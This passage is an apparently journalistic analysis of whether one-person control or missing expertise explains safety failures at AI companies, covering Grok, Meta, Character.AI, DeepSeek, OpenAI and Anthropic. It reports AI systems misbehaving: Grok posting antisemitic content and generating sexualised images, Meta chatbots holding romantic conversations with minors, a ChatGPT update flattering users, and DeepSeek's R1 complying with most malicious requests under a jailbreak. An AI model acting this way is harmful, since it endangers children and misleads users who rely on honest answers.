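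SpaceX's shareholders can't easily go to court either. To sue the directors on the company's behalf, a shareholder must own 3% of its shares, worth $52.5 billion at the $1.75 trillion valuation given in Reuters' *SpaceX IPO filing shows Elon Musk can retain board control* (2026). Anthropic's shareholders need $2 million of stock to sue over its public benefit.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

In February 2025 an xAI employee changed Grok's standing instructions so that it would ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI reversed the change after users noticed it. Babuschkin said the employee had not asked for approval and, having come from OpenAI, had not yet absorbed xAI's culture (Fortune, 2025). In May another unauthorised change led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI promised tighter checks.

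On 8 July, days after Musk praised an update to Grok, the chatbot posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". By that evening xAI was removing posts and had taken steps to block hate speech before Grok posted it, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI apologised three days later and said outdated code had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users.

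Maginative reported that Poland complained to the European Commission about insults to its politicians and that Turkey blocked some of Grok's content. But xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, the day after the posts, and within a week the US defence department awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million. xAI had responded quickly, but the incident was the third time in five months that it had failed to control what instructions its chatbot was following.

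### The sexualised images

The second scandal developed more slowly, and employees expected it. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, draws on internal documents and accounts from more than six former employees. Musk returned to xAI's offices in spring 2025 and promoted a new measure of success, "user active seconds", which tracked how long people talked to Grok. The company released flirtatious AI companions and stopped advising staff to skip sexual material when labelling data. One worker on the image generator estimated that it fulfilled about 90% of requests to undress someone.

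Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that Grok's image-editing tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. They also knew that X's filters would miss many of these images, because the filters compared pictures with a database of known illegal images, which would not include newly generated ones. Some staff could not work out which xAI team to tell. xAI's own AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens at OpenAI. Three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced in early December that they were leaving. X gave every user the image-editing tools that same month.

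The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, 23,000 of which appeared to show children. That is more than 11,000 an hour. An earlier analysis cited by Salvaggio (2026) put the rate at about 6,700. Both figures are estimates that depend on what counts as sexualised, but either is far too high to blame on a few determined users.

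xAI was silent at first. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology* (2026) noted that an apparent apology for an image of two young girls, made on 28 December, was only Grok's answer to a user's request. On 9 January, 12 days after that image, xAI limited image generation on X to paying users. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok. X then announced that it would stop edits showing real people in revealing clothes wherever such images are illegal, but Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans could still make them in the Grok app. Musk said that he knew of no naked images of minors and that Grok's operating principle was to obey local law.

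The scandal did not hurt Grok's popularity. Average daily downloads from 1 to 19 January were 72% higher than over the same days in December, and the app, which had ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT, rose into Apple's top ten.

Explicit images of famous women were still on xAI's platform in June (IBTimes UK, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, 2026). In July, xAI sued a South Carolina man whom it accused of using Grok to make child abuse material, its first such case against a user (Stanciuc, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, 2026). Later that month, Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026). The two cases rest on opposite views of whether the user who requests such material or the company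 that built the tool is responsible for it.

Virginia and Oregon took the second view when they sued Musk's companies on 23 November. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to win users and that, under Grok's instructions, words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean underage. The company replied that such material is abhorrent, that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics, and that it reports offenders to the police (AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026)). Virginia's allegations are unproven and rely heavily on press reports. However, other large AI companies strictly limited edits to pictures of real people, so safeguards were feasible.

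European regulators have moved more slowly than xAI. The Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 and had not reached a decision by early December. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. None of X's three reports assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item", according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

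Public accounts of these months include no action by any director other than Musk. SpaceX did warn investors that it could lose access to some markets because of the inquiries, according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026).

### What Musk feared and what xAI did

Musk called AI humanity's biggest existential threat in 2014, earlier than most people who now run AI companies. His record at xAI can be read as consistent with that fear, because sexual images, however harmful, are a different problem from AI escaping human control. Musk has also argued that training AI to be "politically correct" is dangerous because it teaches the system to lie. One former employee said Musk regarded safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

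The size of the safety team counts against this defence, because those two or three people were also supposed to stop users from building cyberweapons, a danger that anyone worried about catastrophe should take seriously. After two more co-founders left in February 2026, Musk told staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration" (Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026)). xAI started hiring more safety staff after the scandal, but Musk's early warnings about AI were a poor guide to how much his company would spend on preventing harm.

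### Meta's chatbots and children

Zuckerberg holds about 61% of Meta's votes. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would hold sexual conversations with accounts registered to minors, and that Zuckerberg had pushed staff to make the bots less restricted. Meta called the newspaper's tests manufactured but made some changes.

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta rulebook that allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed the document was genuine, called the examples mistakes, and said it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. A US senator opened an inquiry the day after the report. Two weeks later Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid discussing romance, self-harm and eating disorders with teenagers, and in January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters.

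Yann LeCun's scepticism about losing control of AI had little to do with the chatbots' flirting with children. He ran or advised a research laboratory, while a separate product group built the chatbots. Someone who doubts that AI will seize power can still object to such behaviour.

Lack of expertise is also a poor explanation. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rulebook. Court documents that New Mexico released in January 2026 indicate that safety staff had objected to giving minors access to romantic AI companions and that Zuckerberg allowed it. Meta replied that the state had quoted selectively and that Zuckerberg had wanted explicit companions kept from younger users. The board did not make the decision in either account.

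### Character.AI and the limits of research skill

Few founders have had better technical credentials than Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, and De Freitas led the development of an early Google chatbot. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Google's managers declined to release the chatbot, saying at least once that it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. The two men left Google and, in September 2022, opened a service where anyone could talk to invented characters.

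In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who had become attached to one of these characters, died by suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. Google had by then rehired both founders in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion, so other managers had to respond. On the day the lawsuit became public, they announced new protections, including messages directing users to a crisis line. More families sued, one of them over the death of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado. In November 2025, 13 months after Garcia sued, the company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with several families in January 2026. Futurism reported that Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October. The lawsuits may have contributed to the bankruptcy, but the company had also lost its founders and turned away some of its most enthusiastic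 users.

The founders' research skill did not visibly protect these children, and it may have increased the danger by making the characters more convincing. Their time at Google is an unusually close comparison because they wanted to release a similar product there. Google's managers had a large business to protect and could refuse. At Character.AI, the founders ran the company and their investors wanted growth.

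### DeepSeek's weak safeguards

DeepSeek's ownership resembles xAI's, but its known harms differ. Liang came from quantitative finance, and his hedge fund financed DeepSeek, so the company did not need to hold users' attention to survive. It has not built its business around companion characters.

DeepSeek's main documented weakness is that its models are easy to misuse. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a version of the company's R1 model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The center may be biased, because the US government sees DeepSeek as a rival country's champion, but the gap is very large.

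That month, DeepSeek published its own tests in *Nature*, rating R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with an older OpenAI model. Safety improved when a separate filter screened the conversation, but anyone who downloads the model can leave the filter out. DeepSeek had also joined 16 other Chinese companies in signing voluntary safety commitments in December 2024.

When the security firm Wiz found an unprotected database of DeepSeek users' chats in January 2025, the company secured it within about an hour. DeepSeek was less cooperative with Italy's privacy regulator, which blocked the app that month after the company replied that European law did not apply to it. Harm to DeepSeek's users may be harder to discover, because fewer journalists and lawyers can investigate a private company in Hangzhou.

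### Incidents at labs with specialists

Failures at labs without safety specialists prove little unless labs with them did better. OpenAI had a large safety staff in April 2025, when it released a ChatGPT update that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. Some of its testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users in trials liked the update. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

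That August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's conversations with him. OpenAI denied responsibility and introduced parental controls about a month later.

Dario Amodei's background in safety did not prevent Anthropic's best-documented early failure, which harmed authors. In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, found that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. Its founders had wanted to avoid what Amodei called a "legal/practice/business slog". Alsup ruled that training on lawfully bought books was legal but that keeping a pirated library was not, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion.

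| Case | Did one person control the votes? | Relevant expertise in the company | First major restriction or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's images | Yes | X's safety staff; a tiny team at xAI | 12 days after an image of two girls |
| Meta's chatbots | Yes | Safety staff and a chief ethicist | Four months after the first press report |
| DeepSeek's safeguards | Yes | Unknown | Published safety tests eight months after R1's release |
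| Character.AI | Not publicly known | Leading machine-learning researchers | Ban on open-ended chat for minors 13 months after Garcia's lawsuit |
| ChatGPT and teenagers | No | Large safety staff | Parental controls a month after the Raines' lawsuit |
| Anthropic's pirated books | No | Safety specialists among the founders | Settlement about a year after the authors' lawsuit |

The times aren't a fair basis for ranking the companies because they start from different events. The number of lawsuits isn't either, because ChatGPT has far more users than Character.AI had, and Anthropic limits its consumer app to adults and sells largely to businesses.

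### Missing expertise or one person's control

Missing expertise was probably not the main cause, because people at these companies had reason to expect the problems. X's safety staff were not surprised, and according to New Mexico, Meta's were not either. Character.AI's founders had already heard Google's objections to a similar chatbot. The most important knowledge at X and Meta came from people who moderate content and protect children, and the seven groups used to classify founders and directors do not include that occupation. A specialist in the risk of losing control of AI, such as Hendrycks, might have had no more to say about doctored photographs than an engineer.

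One person's control can't be the whole cause either, because a teenager's death was also linked to OpenAI's products, and no single shareholder controls OpenAI. Companies that compete for users' time have a reason to make chatbots agreeable and hard to leave, whoever controls the company. DeepSeek, which had one controlling owner and less need to hold users' attention, had different problems.

Who controls a lab seems to matter most after someone has given a warning. At OpenAI, safety objections stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. At xAI, people who objected could appeal only to Musk, who had set the goal they objected to, and several of them left. Musk's control would also have let him switch off the image tools within hours. Ashley St. Clair, whom Grok's users had targeted, said he could end the abuse single-handedly. She was in a custody dispute with him, but his voting power supports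 her claim.

Fan and Nguyen propose that the law require every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board. At Character.AI, such a committee might have forced an earlier discussion of child safety. At xAI in 2023, Musk would have been the only possible member, and at SpaceX he could replace any member who disagreed with him.
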